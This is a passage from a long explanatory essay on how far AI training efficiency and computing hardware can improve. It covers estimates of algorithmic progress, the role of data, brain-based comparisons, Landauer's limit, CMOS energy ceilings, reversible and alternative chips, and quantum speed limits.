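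The result is very sensitive to k, which comes from only four models in each generation. The first two generations imply yearly gains of 5 and 4 times and the third implies 20 times, with a full range of 1 to 50. Ho and colleagues also assumed that k stays the same over time, which means a better method helps small and large runs equally.

The highest well-known estimate comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) measures how quickly the training compute needed to reproduce an ability falls after a model first reaches it. It takes a series of scores on an index of ten tests and, for each one, fits a line through the models that reached it with less training compute than any before them. The slopes have a weighted average of about a 60-fold reduction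 in compute per year and a median of 16-fold. They range from 2-fold to 30,000-fold per year, and the highest covers less than seven months. MIRI's researcher forecast a 20-fold reduction for the following year, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 200-fold.

In the discussion of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, a critic suggested that the result depended on Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, two models widely thought to have used compute inefficiently. The critic withdrew the claim because removing them lowered the average only to 44× per year and left the median at 16×. Other objections are harder to answer. Developers may have tuned later models to the tests or trained them on leaked test questions. Reasoning models also use more compute when they answer, which training compute doesn't include. Even so, the critic predicted that the training compute needed to reach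 one level of performance would fall thirteenfold in a year.

The three estimates hold different things fixed:

| Estimate | Fixed level of performance | What counts as progress | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | Loss in predicting text | Better methods and data in pretraining | About 3 times |
| Ho and colleagues | Combined score on 38 tests | Any better software, but excluding distilled models | About 6 times |
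| MIRI | Score on an index of ten tests | Anything that lets a later model use less compute, including distillation | 16 to 60 times |

The highest estimates are the most relevant to how soon a developer's competitors will catch up, because competitors can copy published methods and train on the outputs of existing models. These advantages don't help a developer at the frontier, who has no better model to learn from, so the lower estimates are more relevant to how far the best models can improve.

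For pretraining alone, the evidence is fairly consistent. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three estimates that efficiency improves threefold to fourfold a year, including a guess by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. With post-training included, Epoch AI's best guess is tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from twofold to fiftyfold. Ho finds that figure hard to explain because it implies that efficiency improved about a millionfold in the almost six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, although their designs are not very different.

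### Testing the innovations one by one

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to find out which inventions produced the 22,000-fold gain. They trained a transformer with 3.6 million parameters, swapped individual modern components for older ones and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss.

| Change | Efficiency gain |
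|---|---|
| AdamW instead of an older optimiser, the rule for updating parameters | 1.87 |
| Rescaling the signals before each layer's main calculation instead of after it | 1.87 |
| A newer way to represent the positions of tokens | 1.44 |
| A newer activation function, the non-linear step in each layer | 1.17 |
| Newer learning-rate schedules | Less than 1.05 |

These gains don't simply multiply. Gundlach and his colleagues also built a transformer with four older components at once. If the individual gains multiplied, it would have needed 3.43 times as much compute, but it needed only 1.33 times as much. An old component may work worse in a modern network than in the kind of network it was designed for, so replacing one part at a time exaggerates that part's importance.

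The transformer's roughly sixfold advantage over the LSTM at this scale was also far below the 2024 study's estimate of about 60. From other papers, Gundlach and his colleagues estimated that sparse models add a factor of about 2. All the innovations together, including those known only from the literature, came to a factor of less than 100, so the rest of the 22,000-fold gain had to have other sources.

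### Gains that grow with scale

According to Gundlach and colleagues, most of the missing gain comes from the transformer, whose advantage over the LSTM grows with compute. When they trained models of several sizes, the transformer's reducible loss fell as C^-0.093 and the LSTM's as C^-0.067, where C is compute. Doubling the compute therefore lowered reducible loss by 6.2% for the transformer and 4.5% for the LSTM. At these rates, each tenfold increase in the transformer's compute makes its efficiency advantage about 2.4 times larger.

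When extended to the size of leading runs in 2023, these trends and the other gains multiply to a factor of 6,930, which leaves a factor of 3.2 of the 22,000 unexplained. Better data, better ways of dividing text into tokens and many small innovations could account for the rest. Replacing LSTMs with transformers and switching to Chinchilla's split between parameters and data together give a factor of 2,700, or 89% of the 6,930 on a logarithmic scale.

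The gain from switching to Chinchilla's split grows with the size of the training run, without any new invention. According to the paper's formula, a developer who followed the earlier advice of Kaplan and colleagues would use almost 10 times as much compute as necessary at 2e23 FLOP and about 280 times as much at 5e26. With the corrected Chinchilla fit, the second figure is closer to 70. But this gain is measured against a rule that developers stopped following years ago.

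The choice of baseline can even determine whether we measure any progress. Suppose a developer trains the same kind of sparse transformer each year with more compute. Its efficiency advantage over an LSTM grows by about 63% a year, but its advantage over an ordinary transformer stays at about a factor of 2, so the rate of progress measured against the ordinary transformer is zero. Both measurements are correct, but only the second is useful to someone who already has transformers.

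The extrapolation is the weakest part of the study. Epoch AI points out that the experiments used at most about 1e18 FLOP, around 100,000 times less than the runs they are meant to explain. A revised appendix starts from a lower total for 2023, 3,360, which ranges from 485 to 35,860 if the difference between the two exponents is 25% smaller or larger and the curves are anchored at 1e16 FLOP. The results also depend on how well each method was tuned. Researchers long thought that SGD, the older optimiser in the experiments, was far worse than its successors for transformers, until others found settings that closed most of the gap. LSTMs have been tuned much less than transformers at large scale, so better settings might shrink the transformer's advantage.

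If the finding holds, the best training method may depend on the compute budget, even for one kind of data. For example, the fitted curves for the transformer and the LSTM would cross at about 1e13 FLOP, with the LSTM ahead below that point, though no experiment confirmed this crossing. A developer who tests ideas only in small runs may reject the method that would perform best in a large run. *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, describes this as weak evidence that past progress is a poor guide to future progress. Some of the measured gains would not have appeared if compute had not kept growing.

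### How much comes from better data

Most measures of algorithmic progress include improvements in training data. *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, an experiment published on podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's website, tried to separate the effect of data from that of other improvements. It combined public model designs and datasets from 2019 to 2025, trained models with up to 1e19 FLOP and tested them on ten fairly easy sets of questions. The oldest combination was GPT-2's design with OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had recommended. The newest was the design of OLMo 2, an open model, with UltraFineWeb, a much larger dataset filtered by a program that predicts which text will help a model most.

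Over the six years, better data reduced the required compute by a factor of 12.0 and better designs by a factor of 3.7. Together they reduced it by a factor of about 15, or 1.57 per year. This is well below 44, the product of the two factors, so the separate gains again did not fully multiply.

In both this experiment and the one by Gundlach and colleagues, changes made to the transformer since its early years saved little compute in small runs. The experiments used different tests and different sets of innovations, which makes their agreement more convincing. But many innovations mainly help by making more compute usable, because they prevent large runs from becoming unstable or running out of memory. A comparison of small models at equal FLOP can't measure this benefit.

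The gain from better data may also be smaller at the frontier. Small models have little capacity, so removing poor text helps them a lot, while large models may be able to learn from nearly everything. Strict filtering also leaves less text, so a large run would have to reuse the same text many times. Most of the datasets in the experiment were selected from the same collection of web pages, and there is a limit to how much developers can filter a fixed collection. Gundlach and his colleagues cite a large comparison in which one carefully filtered dataset gave a claimed tenfold gain, while most common web datasets were within a factor of 3 of each other.

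For recent models, the evidence that data matter is indirect. Epoch AI notes that abilities improved over about a year with little growth in training compute, which better data would explain more easily than methods that need scale. Developers also spend billions of dollars on data and now use large amounts of text written by other models. A post introducing Beren's (2025) essay *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* to another forum concludes that progress will slow if developers run out of new data between 2028 and 2031. In the essay, Beren is more cautious about the recent trend and sees signs that methods are starting to contribute more, including successful reinforcement learning, DeepSeek's changes to the transformer and a new optimiser called Muon. He adds that reinforcement learning also depended on data, because it began to work well only once pretrained models could solve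 some problems by themselves.

### The bitter lesson

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, published the essay *The Bitter Lesson* in 2019. He argued that general methods that can use ever more computation eventually do much better than methods that build in human knowledge of a problem. In chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision, researchers worked hard to encode what experts knew. This helped at first, but larger-scale search and learning later did better. Sutton called the lesson bitter because researchers find it hard to accept that their insights into a problem mattered so little in the end.

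"The Bitter Lesson" is about which methods work best as computation gets cheaper, so it doesn't imply that the choice of method is unimportant. For example, the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows with compute. The lesson also gives a reason to expect that people's careful selection of data will matter less in larger runs, though nobody has tested this at the frontier. Sutton's evidence was a handful of historical cases, and he did not estimate the size of the effect.

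A comment on *Algorithmic Improvement Is Probably Faster Than Scaling Now* goes further, arguing that if computation had never become cheaper, most of the algorithmic innovations would not have happened, because researchers could not have afforded the trial and error that led to them. If that is right, a correct estimate that half of progress came from better methods would not imply that researchers could have discovered those methods with a fixed supply of chips.

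### The brain as a yardstick

Past trends can't show where progress will end, so some researchers compare training with human learning. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) estimates that better software could increase effective compute by about 12 orders of magnitude, setting aside separate gains from better chips and more energy. Forethought describes the work as a rough research note. The calculation is:

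- Human lifetime learning takes about 1e24 FLOP.
- A future model, which Forethought calls GPT-6, takes 1e29 FLOP to train. If each of its computations is as useful as one in a human brain, its training is 5 orders of magnitude less efficient than a person's.
- Better data than people learn from, and better algorithms than the brain's, add another 4 to 10 orders of magnitude.

The total is 9 to 15, with a midpoint of 12.

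The figure of 1e29 FLOP is a projection by Forethought, which assumed that training compute would grow as much from GPT-4 to GPT-6 as it did from GPT-2 to GPT-4. The largest known training run used 5e26 FLOP, which is 2.7 orders of magnitude more than 1e24. Using that run instead of the projection gives a total of 6.7 to 12.7 orders of magnitude, with a midpoint of 9.7, which lowers the estimate by a factor of 200.

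Both starting points imply the same final efficiency, because a larger starting model has more room for improvement. Reducing 1e24 by 4 to 10 orders of magnitude gives 1e14 to 1e20 FLOP, with a midpoint of 1e17. An H100 at its peak rate performs 1e17 operations in 100 seconds, so Forethought's central estimate implies that some method could do the equivalent of a human lifetime of learning on a single chip in that time. At the cautious end of the range, one chip would need about 28 hours.

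The figure for human learning is uncertain. A brain that performs the equivalent of 1e15 FLOP/s reaches 1e24 FLOP in about 32 years. But neurons don't do floating-point arithmetic, so the equivalent rate depends on how much detail a computer would have to reproduce. If the rate were 1e17 FLOP/s, those 32 years would take 1e26 FLOP, and the largest known training run would have used only five times as much. At 1e13 FLOP/s, the gap would be 4.7 orders of magnitude, compared with 2.7 at 1e15.

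Counting only the compute a brain uses in a lifetime also leaves out evolution. One could treat evolution as research, which the usual definition of training compute also excludes. But if a newborn's brain already contains useful knowledge, evolution did some of the training too, and leaving it out is like ignoring the teacher model's compute in distillation. The human genome could contribute a lot even though it holds less than a gigabyte, far too little to specify every connection in the brain. The theory of universal search shows that a few hundred well-chosen bits can save an astronomical amount of search, and evolution may have needed an enormous number of trials to find such bits.

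People also learn from different data. Someone who read 250 words a minute for 16 hours a day over 30 years would read about 2.6 billion words, less than a ten-thousandth of a 40-trillion-token dataset. But a child gets much more information through sight, hearing and touch, and can test guesses by acting. The brain may also compute more per word. If it used 1e24 FLOP in total, that would be about 4e14 per word, compared with about 1.3e13 per token for a training run of 5e26 FLOP on 40 trillion tokens. Humans' advantage over models is therefore much larger in how little text they need than in how little computation they need. In a talk transcribed as Web Directions' *The data black hole at the center of AI*, the speaker doubts that models have become much better at learning from little data in recent years, even though they need less compute than before.

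The most serious problem is that an efficiency gain has to be measured at a fixed level of performance, and people and models have different abilities. A language model can answer questions on far more subjects than any one person has studied, so matching its knowledge could take a person many lifetimes. On tasks that people learn quickly and the model can't do at all, the ratio of the computation they need is undefined. A gap of 2.7 orders of magnitude is therefore an average over unspecified tasks. The comparison does show that a physical system can learn to do many difficult things with perhaps 1e24 operations, but not that a model with all of today's abilities could be trained with so few.

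### Going beyond the brain

The last 4 to 10 orders of magnitude contribute more than half of Forethought's total, and the evidence for them is the weakest. There are reasonable arguments that the brain is not the limit. People spend little of their lives in focused study, and they have to communicate through language. The brain has few experiences to learn from relative to its size, and evolution had to work within the constraints of biology. People also differ a lot in ability, which suggests the typical brain is not close to the best possible one.

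None of these arguments gives a number. In the discussion of *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, Tom Davidson, who made the underlying estimate with a co-author, said he had asked people what improvements were possible and how large the gains might be, then had others review the results. He called the estimates "especially speculative" and agreed that the true uncertainty was much wider than his published range. After one reviewer suggested that further fundamental improvements were possible, he included them to avoid being too conservative.

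The calculation also multiplies the gains from several sources by adding their orders of magnitude. In both experiments described above, the combined gains were much smaller than the product of the separate ones. Gains from better data and better algorithms could overlap in the same way, for instance if a better algorithm depends less on carefully chosen data. Forethought's range is best read as informed guesses about how far away the limit might be. A limit only two or three orders of magnitude away would be consistent with everything researchers have measured so far.

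### Is there a proven minimum?

For some classical problems, mathematicians know how much further algorithms can improve. Sorting n items by comparing them in pairs takes at least about n × log₂ n comparisons in the worst case, and known methods come close. *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve* (2021) found that researchers in the 1970s improved 34% of the families of algorithms already known, and that the rate later fell. It may have fallen partly because some of the algorithms were already optimal.

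No comparable result is known for training a language model. A proof would need an exact definition of the task, and nobody has one for writing useful text or software. Even for precisely defined problems, proving that every method must be slow is very hard. Most researchers believe NP-complete problems require exponential time, but the best proven lower limits on the size of a general logic circuit that solves them are only a few times the length of the input.

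Stronger limits exist for restricted kinds of learning. Suppose each example is a string of n bits, labeled 1 if an odd number of the bits in some secret set of positions are 1, and 0 otherwise. In the 1990s Michael Kearns proved that a learner can't find the rule efficiently if it sees only averages over the data, each with a small error. Gradient descent with noisy updates works in much the same way. But a program that treats the examples as linear equations can find the secret set from slightly more than n error-free examples, in about n³ steps. So a limit on one family of methods may not apply to a new kind of method. The cryptographic argument against learning encrypted patterns covers every efficient method, but it applies only to data designed to hide their structure and depends on an unproven assumption.

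The remaining limit is the computation needed to read the data. If a model has to learn a terabyte of information, its training program must read at least that much. At 16 bits per operation, this takes 5e11 operations, about 15 orders of magnitude fewer than the largest known run used. Even Forethought's most optimistic figure is compatible with this minimum, but the minimum is no reason to think that any method could get near it.

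## How much computation can a joule buy?

Better training methods reduce the number of operations learning takes, but each operation still uses energy. An H100 performs at most about 1.4e12 16-bit operations per joule, which is the energy a one-watt device uses in a second. The best available estimate of the limit for chips of this kind is about 200 times higher. Thermodynamics would allow tens of thousands of times more than that, and it sets no fixed minimum energy per operation for a computer that never erases information.

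### Landauer's limit

In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, argued that a computer must give off heat whenever it erases information. Suppose a particle can sit in either of two wells, and its position stores a bit, with the left well for 0 and the right for 1. If both are equally likely, the memory has an entropy of k ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38e-23 joules per kelvin). Resetting the bit to 0 moves the particle to the left well wherever it started. Only one state is then possible, so the memory's entropy is zero. By the second law of thermodynamics, total entropy can't fall on average, so the surroundings must gain at least k ln 2. At an absolute temperature T, this means that

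heat per erased bit ≥ kT ln 2

At room temperature (300 kelvin), the limit is about 2.9e-21 joules, so a joule is enough to erase at most 3.5e20 bits. Cooling the computer to 3 kelvin lowers the limit to a hundredth of that, but even an ideal refrigerator must do 99 joules of work to move each joule of heat from the computer into a room at 300 kelvin, which cancels the saving.

Ordinary logic routinely erases information. An AND gate, for example, outputs 1 if both its inputs are 1, and 0 otherwise. Three different pairs of inputs produce 0, so unless the computer has stored the inputs elsewhere, it loses the information about which pair it had.

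### Measuring the heat of one bit

Nobody tested the limit directly for about fifty years, because the amounts of heat are so small. Bérut, Petrosyan and Ciliberto (2015), in *Information and thermodynamics*, describe an experiment with a glass bead 2 micrometres wide, suspended in water. A laser switched rapidly between two nearby spots, creating two wells, so the bead's position could store one bit. To erase the bit, they lowered the barrier between the wells, moved the container so that the water dragged the bead towards one side, and raised the barrier again. As they slowed the erasure, the average heat, calculated from the bead's recorded path, fell towards Landauer's limit.

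Their procedure left the bead in the correct well at most about 95% of the time. At that reliability, the minimum work for erasure is 0.49 kT, compared with 0.69 kT for a perfect erasure. Jun, Gavrilov and Bechhoefer (2014), in *High-precision test of Landauer's principle in a feedback trap*, avoided this problem with a higher barrier. A camera tracked a fluorescent particle, and every 10 milliseconds a computer adjusted the voltages that pushed it, so that it moved as if it were in two wells separated by a barrier. Very slow erasure took an average of 0.71 ± 0.03 kT of work, which agrees with the predicted 0.69 kT. In a control experiment, they lowered and raised the barrier in the same way but didn't push the particle to one side. This erased nothing and took only 0.05 kT of work.

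Faster erasure takes more energy. In this experiment, the extra work was about 1.39 kT when an erasure took 15 seconds, which brought the total to three times the limit. The extra work was inversely proportional to the erasure time, so getting within 10% of the limit would have taken about five minutes per bit. A transistor is far faster than a particle drifting through water, but *Finite-time Landauer principle* (2020) analyses the same kind of extra work in general. The amount at a given speed also depends on how the bit is erased.

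Other experiments have used different kinds of memory. In *Experimental test of Landauer's principle in single-bit operations on nanomagnetic memory bits*, Hong, Lambson and colleagues (2016) switched tiny magnets and found a result consistent with the limit. IEEE Spectrum's *Zeptojoule nanomagnetic switch supports fundamental limit of computing* put the average energy at about 6e-21 joules, which is twice the limit, but the difference is within the measurement uncertainty. In *Heat production and error probability relation in Landauer reset at effective temperature*, Neri and López-Suárez (2016) came close to the limit with a micro-mechanical device. *Physical Foundations of Landauer's Principle* (2019) describes a test on a single atom.

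The measurements agree well with the theoretical argument, though some physicists and philosophers still dispute it. The measurements count only the energy used by the memory itself. The lasers, cameras and computers around it used far more, so none of these devices was an efficient computer.

### Where a chip's energy goes

Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, collected rough figures for CMOS, the transistor technology behind nearly all of today's processors:

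| Operation | Energy in joules |
|---|---|
| Switching a logic gate | 1e-16 to 1e-13 |
| One 16-bit floating-point operation | 1.5e-13 |
| Sending a bit across a chip | 6e-13 |
| Reading a bit from external memory | 5e-12 |
| Sending a bit to another chip | 1e-12 to 1e-11 |

Reading a 16-bit number from external memory takes about 8e-11 joules, the same energy as 500 operations. A chip therefore has to use each number many times after fetching it. Matrix multiplication makes this possible, because each number in an n × n matrix takes part in n multiplications.

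At its peak rate, an H100 uses about 7e-13 joules per 16-bit operation. This is nearly five times the energy needed for the arithmetic alone and about 240 million times Landauer's limit for erasing one bit.

Much of a chip's energy goes into charging wires. The chip represents a 1 by raising a wire or transistor to a voltage V. If its capacitance (the charge it holds per volt) is C, charging and discharging it once turns C × V² joules into heat. Smaller transistors have less capacitance, but the capacitance of a metre of wire has hardly changed since 2007, and a modern chip contains kilometres of wire. A 2004 study attributed about half of a processor's switching energy to its wires, and Ho and colleagues think the share has probably grown.

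Transistors also leak a little current when they are not switching. The H100's 80 billion transistors would waste 520 watts while idle if each leaked 10 billionths of an ampere, as in an older design. In the early 2000s, industry forecasters expected leakage to become the largest part of a chip's power use, but it didn't, largely because manufacturers adopted transistors with a raised, fin-shaped channel. The same number of transistors would waste about a hundredth of a watt at the leakage Ho and colleagues cite for one version of this design.

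### The ceiling for present technology

Ho and colleagues left leakage out of their model because it should stay small in an efficient chip. That leaves two terms, one for switching transistors and one for charging wires:

energy per FLOP = Q × N + c × L × N × V²

They considered 4-bit arithmetic and gave each quantity a range of values that future chips might reach:

| Quantity | Best case | Worst case |
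|---|---|---|
| Q, energy per transistor switch | 3e-20 joules | 1e-18 joules |
| N, switches (and wires charged) per FLOP | 30 | 3,000 |
| c, capacitance per metre of wire | 2e-11 farads | 2e-10 farads |
| L, length of wire per switch | 12.5 nanometres | 190 nanometres |
| V, supply voltage | 0.1 volts | 0.6 volts |

The energy per switch is 10 to 350 times Landauer's limit because a chip has to be reliable. The chance that thermal motion flips a bit by pushing it over an energy barrier E is roughly e^(-E/kT) per attempt. If the barrier were at Landauer's limit, kT ln 2, that chance would be one half and the chip would be useless. The chance falls to around 7e-19 with a barrier of about 42 kT, which is in the middle of the range.

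The estimate for N starts from an efficient circuit for multiplying two 4-bit numbers, which needs about 300 transistors. If only a tenth of them switch in each operation, N is 30. The worst case allows for control circuits and more frequent switching. An H100 has about 148,000 transistors for each 16-bit operation it performs per clock cycle, though many of them are used for other purposes.

Lowering the voltage would greatly reduce the energy lost in the wires, which is proportional to the square of the voltage. Going from today's 0.7 volts to 0.1 would cut the loss by a factor of 49. In theory a transistor can switch at 0.036 volts, but its "on" current would then be only about four times its "off" current, and correcting the resulting errors would probably use up the energy saved.

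At the geometric midpoint of each range, transistors and wires each use about 5e-17 joules per FLOP, which together allow about 9e15 FLOP per joule. Ho and colleagues instead drew many random combinations of values and got a central estimate of 4.7e15 FLOP per joule. Their estimate is lower because high energy use in either transistors or wires is enough to make a chip inefficient.

Ho and colleagues converted the result to 16 bits by assuming that energy grows with the square of the precision, as the number of steps in long multiplication does. Sixteen-bit numbers are four times as long as 4-bit numbers, so the ceiling falls by a factor of 16, to 2.9e14 FLOP per joule, which is 207 times the H100's efficiency. The uncertainty is about a factor of five in each direction, and they summarise the possible improvement as 50 to 1,000 times.

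The 16-bit ceiling depends on how energy is assumed to grow with precision. If energy grew only in proportion to the number of bits, as it does when a chip moves data, the ceiling would be about 1.2e15 operations per joule, more than 800 times the H100's efficiency. The best case for wire length, however, mostly considers wires inside the arithmetic unit. At the central ceiling, a 16-bit operation takes 3.4e-15 joules. Reading one number from today's external memory would take as much energy as 23,000 of these operations, so to reach the ceiling, memory would also have to improve enormously, or chips would have to reuse data far more than they do now.

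### How much room the newest chips have used

The newest NVIDIA chip, Rubin, has peak rates of 4e15 FLOP/s at 16 bits, 17.5e15 at 8 bits and 35e15 at 4 bits, according to NVIDIA. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly boosts Vera Rubin performance to ward hyperscalers off AMD Instinct* gives its rated power as 2,300 watts, up from an earlier 1,800. Dividing the peak rates by this power gives the efficiencies in the table, in FLOP per joule:

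| Precision | H100 | Rubin | Central ceiling | Room left above Rubin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 bits | 1.4e12 | 1.7e12 | 2.9e14 | 170 times |
| 8 bits | 2.8e12 | 7.6e12 | 1.2e15 | 150 times |
| 4 bits | Not supported | 1.5e13 | 4.7e15 | 310 times |

At 16 bits, Rubin has achieved almost none of the improvement that Ho and colleagues estimated was possible. Meta's MTIA chip has a higher rated efficiency, up to 2.1e12 according to Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024). At 8 bits, Rubin is 2.7 times as efficient as the H100.

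Both gains are below the historical trend. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* still puts the improvement in energy efficiency at roughly 40% a year, which would compound to a factor of 3.8 over the four years between the H100 and Rubin. If the trend resumed, closing the remaining 170-fold gap would take about 15 years.

NVIDIA has put most of its effort into less precise arithmetic. ServeTheHome's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72 Rack at Hot Chips 2026* (2026) reports that the company also presented hardware that skips values close to zero, which raises its advertised speed to 50e15 operations per second at 4 bits. Precision can't fall much further, because two more halvings would take it from 4 bits to 1. Google takes a similar approach. Its TPU 8t, a chip for training, has about twice the performance per watt of its predecessor, according to ServeTheHome, but without a power rating this can't be converted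 to FLOP per joule.

NVIDIA says a 100-megawatt site can power 40,000 Rubin chips and deliver 1.6e20 FLOP/s at 16 bits, or 1.6e12 FLOP per joule. This looks optimistic, because at 2,300 watts each the chips alone would use 92 megawatts, leaving only 8 megawatts for processors, networks and cooling. The chips probably can't all run at full power together. A real training run would get even fewer FLOP per joule, because its utilisation is well below 100%.

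### How many bits does an operation have to erase?

Forethought estimated how efficient chips could become if designers were not restricted to present technology. An 8-bit operation turns two 8-bit numbers into one, so it loses about 8 bits of information. Forethought rounded this up to 10 to allow for intermediate steps. Dividing 3e20 erasures per joule by 10 gives 3e19 FLOP per joule, about 25,000 times the central ceiling for CMOS at the same precision.

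The two estimates differ so much because Forethought assumes only 10 ideal erasures per operation, with no extra energy for reliability, speed or wires. In the middle of the CMOS ranges, a 4-bit operation switches 300 transistors, each using 60 times Landauer's limit, and the wires use about as much energy again. The total is the energy of about 37,000 ideal erasures.

A circuit that loses a bit at every switch would have a much lower Landauer ceiling than Forethought's, even if each erasure were ideal. The table shows how much the answer depends on this, using 3.5e20 erasures per joule:

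| Erasures per FLOP | 4 bits | 8 bits | 16 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 times the number of bits, as Forethought assumes at 8 bits | 7e19 | 3.5e19 | 1.7e19 |
| 30 at 4 bits, growing with the square of the precision | 1.2e19 | 2.9e18 | 7e17 |
| 3,000 at 4 bits, growing in the same way | 1.2e17 | 2.9e16 | 7e15 |

At 16 bits, the estimates range from 7e15 to 1.7e19 FLOP per joule, a factor of more than 2,000. The physical constant is known precisely, so nearly all of this uncertainty comes from circuit design. Even Forethought's count is not a true minimum, because a multiplication loses information only if the computer discards the inputs, and a chip often keeps them in memory for later use.

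### A run on all the world's energy

Ho and colleagues illustrate their ceiling with a training run that lasts a year and uses as much energy as the whole world did in 2021, about 5e20 joules from all sources. At 2.9e14 FLOP per joule,

5e20 joules × 2.9e14 FLOP per joule ≈ 1.5e35 FLOP

They round this to 1e35, about 300 million times the largest known training run. If training compute kept growing fivefold a year, it would reach that level in about 12 years, so the present rate of growth has to end fairly soon even in this extreme case.

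At the 4.5e11 FLOP per joule estimated for Grok 4's training run, the same energy would be enough for 2e32 FLOP, and at Forethought's ceiling, for 1.5e40 8-bit operations. No developer could use all the world's energy, and the electricity available to a single site is a far stricter limit.

The ceiling of 2.9e14 FLOP per joule also limits how cheap computation can become. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, a dollar buys 36 million joules, enough for about 1e22 FLOP at that ceiling. That is 10,000 times what a dollar buys today if today's price includes the cost of the chips. Once computation gets near that price, cheaper chips will make little difference unless electricity also becomes cheaper.

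### Computing without erasure

A computation that can be run backwards erases nothing, so Landauer's limit doesn't apply to it. An AND gate becomes reversible if it keeps both inputs and flips a third bit only when both inputs are 1. Applying the gate again restores the original state. In 1973 Charles Bennett showed that any computation can be built from reversible steps. The computer runs the program, copies the answer and then runs the program backwards to clear its working memory. This takes about twice as many steps and a lot of extra memory for intermediate results, though repeating some of the work can reduce the memory needed.

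In principle, computers could use far less energy than they do now. At Landauer's limit, erasing all 1.6e13 bits of a model with a trillion 16-bit parameters would take only 5e-8 joules.

Reversible logic saves energy only if the hardware also recovers the charge in its circuits. An ordinary chip connects a wire to the full supply voltage at once and loses ½CV² as heat, where C is the wire's capacitance and V is the supply voltage. An "adiabatic" circuit raises the voltage gradually over a time t and loses about (RC/t) × CV², where R is the resistance. If t is 100 times RC, this loss is a fiftieth of the ordinary chip's. The circuit then returns the charge to the power supply.

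Reversible chips have to run slowly to save energy. Making each operation ten times slower cuts its energy by about a factor of ten, but a developer then needs ten times as many chips to finish on time. The savings are limited because current has more time to leak during a slower operation. Few buyers would want this trade at the 2023 prices that Ho and colleagues give. An H100 cost about $30,000, and five years of electricity for it cost about $3,000. Replacing it with ten equally expensive chips at a tenth of the speed would add $270,000 to the hardware bill and save $2,700 in electricity. Reversible chips would have to be far cheaper, or electricity far more expensive, before slowing down made sense. Designers would also have to rework their circuits so that signals arrive at the right times.

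Experiments have confirmed the principle for single operations. *Physical Foundations of Landauer's Principle* describes a test in which moving charge through a resistor without erasing information used much less than kT ln 2. *Landauer Bound in the Context of Minimal Physical Principles* reports an experiment in which a reversible operation on a bit with an energy of 30 kT lost only 0.01 kT, about a seventieth of Landauer's limit. A complete processor is much harder to build. Vaire Computing, a start-up, said in 2025 that a test chip had recovered part of the energy in its circuits, but that is still far from matching a GPU on a training run.

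### Analogue, optical and thermodynamic chips

The CMOS limit does not apply to several other approaches because they change how a chip represents or moves numbers. None has replaced digital chips for training large models, and the leading products of 2026 are still digital.

An analogue chip can store a model's parameters as electrical conductances. A voltage across a conductance produces a current equal to their product, and currents on a shared wire add up, so the memory performs a matrix multiplication. This avoids moving the parameters, but noise limits the precision, and converting the results to digital form takes energy. IBM measured about 1.2e13 operations per joule on an analogue research chip in 2023, close to Rubin's rating at 4 bits. The chip only ran speech-recognition models that were already trained. Training them on the chip would have required frequent and precise changes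 to the conductances.

Optical chips send signals as light, so they don't have to charge a long wire for each one. They still need lasers, detectors and electronics to convert the signals. In 2025 the company Lightmatter reported a processor that ran several standard neural networks at 6.55e13 operations per second, in a 16-bit format, with about 80 watts of power. That is 8e11 operations per joule, a little over half the H100's rated efficiency, so the energy saved by using light did not yet make up for the energy used by the lasers, detectors and electronics.

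Thermodynamic chips use random thermal fluctuations to draw samples from a probability distribution, while ordinary chips have to calculate random numbers to do this. Extropic, a start-up, claimed in 2025 that its design could generate simple images with about 10,000 times less energy than a GPU. It based the figure on a test with small pictures of clothing, using a model of hardware it had not yet built at that scale.

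## How large and how fast can a single computer be?

Physics also limits how many operations a machine of a given mass can do each second and how much information it can hold, however little energy each operation uses. These limits apply to every possible design, and today's computers are far below them. A larger machine has higher limits, but its parts are further apart, its heat is harder to remove, and with enough mass it would collapse into a black hole.

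### Energy and speed

In 1962 the mathematician Hans Bremermann combined two well-known pieces of physics. A mass m contains an energy of mc², where c is the speed of light. By the uncertainty principle of quantum mechanics, as he interpreted it, an operation that takes a time t needs an energy of at least h/t, where h is Planck's constant (6.6e-34 joule-seconds). Bremermann's limit follows:

operations per second ≤ mc²/h

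*Engines of Parsimony* (Earley, 2020) gives a limit of 1.36e50 operations per second for each kilogram of computer. At that rate, a computer with the mass of the Earth could try all 1.2e77 256-bit encryption keys in about two and a half minutes, using one operation per key. Trying all 512-bit keys would take it about 5e71 years.

The argument had a gap, because the uncertainty principle concerns the spread of a system's energy, and a system with a modest average energy can have an arbitrarily large spread. Margolus and Levitin, in *The maximum speed of dynamical evolution*, proved a limit that depends on the average:

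t ≥ h/4E

Here t is the time a system needs to reach a state fully distinguishable from its starting state, and E is its average energy above its lowest possible energy.

A simple case shows where the formula comes from. A quantum system can be in a combination of states with different energies, and each part of the combination oscillates at a rate proportional to its energy. Suppose one half has zero energy and the other half has energy 2E, so the average is E. The high-energy half oscillates 2E/h times per second. After half an oscillation, which takes a time of h/4E, its sign has reversed and the whole state is fully distinguishable from the original. Margolus and Levitin proved that no other combination with the same average energy can become fully distinguishable from its original state faster.

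A system that alternates between two states can therefore make 4E/h changes per second. One that goes through a long sequence of different states can make only half as many, about 3e33 per second for each joule. The machine holds this energy but doesn't have to use it up, so the theorem limits speed, whereas Landauer's limit concerns heat.

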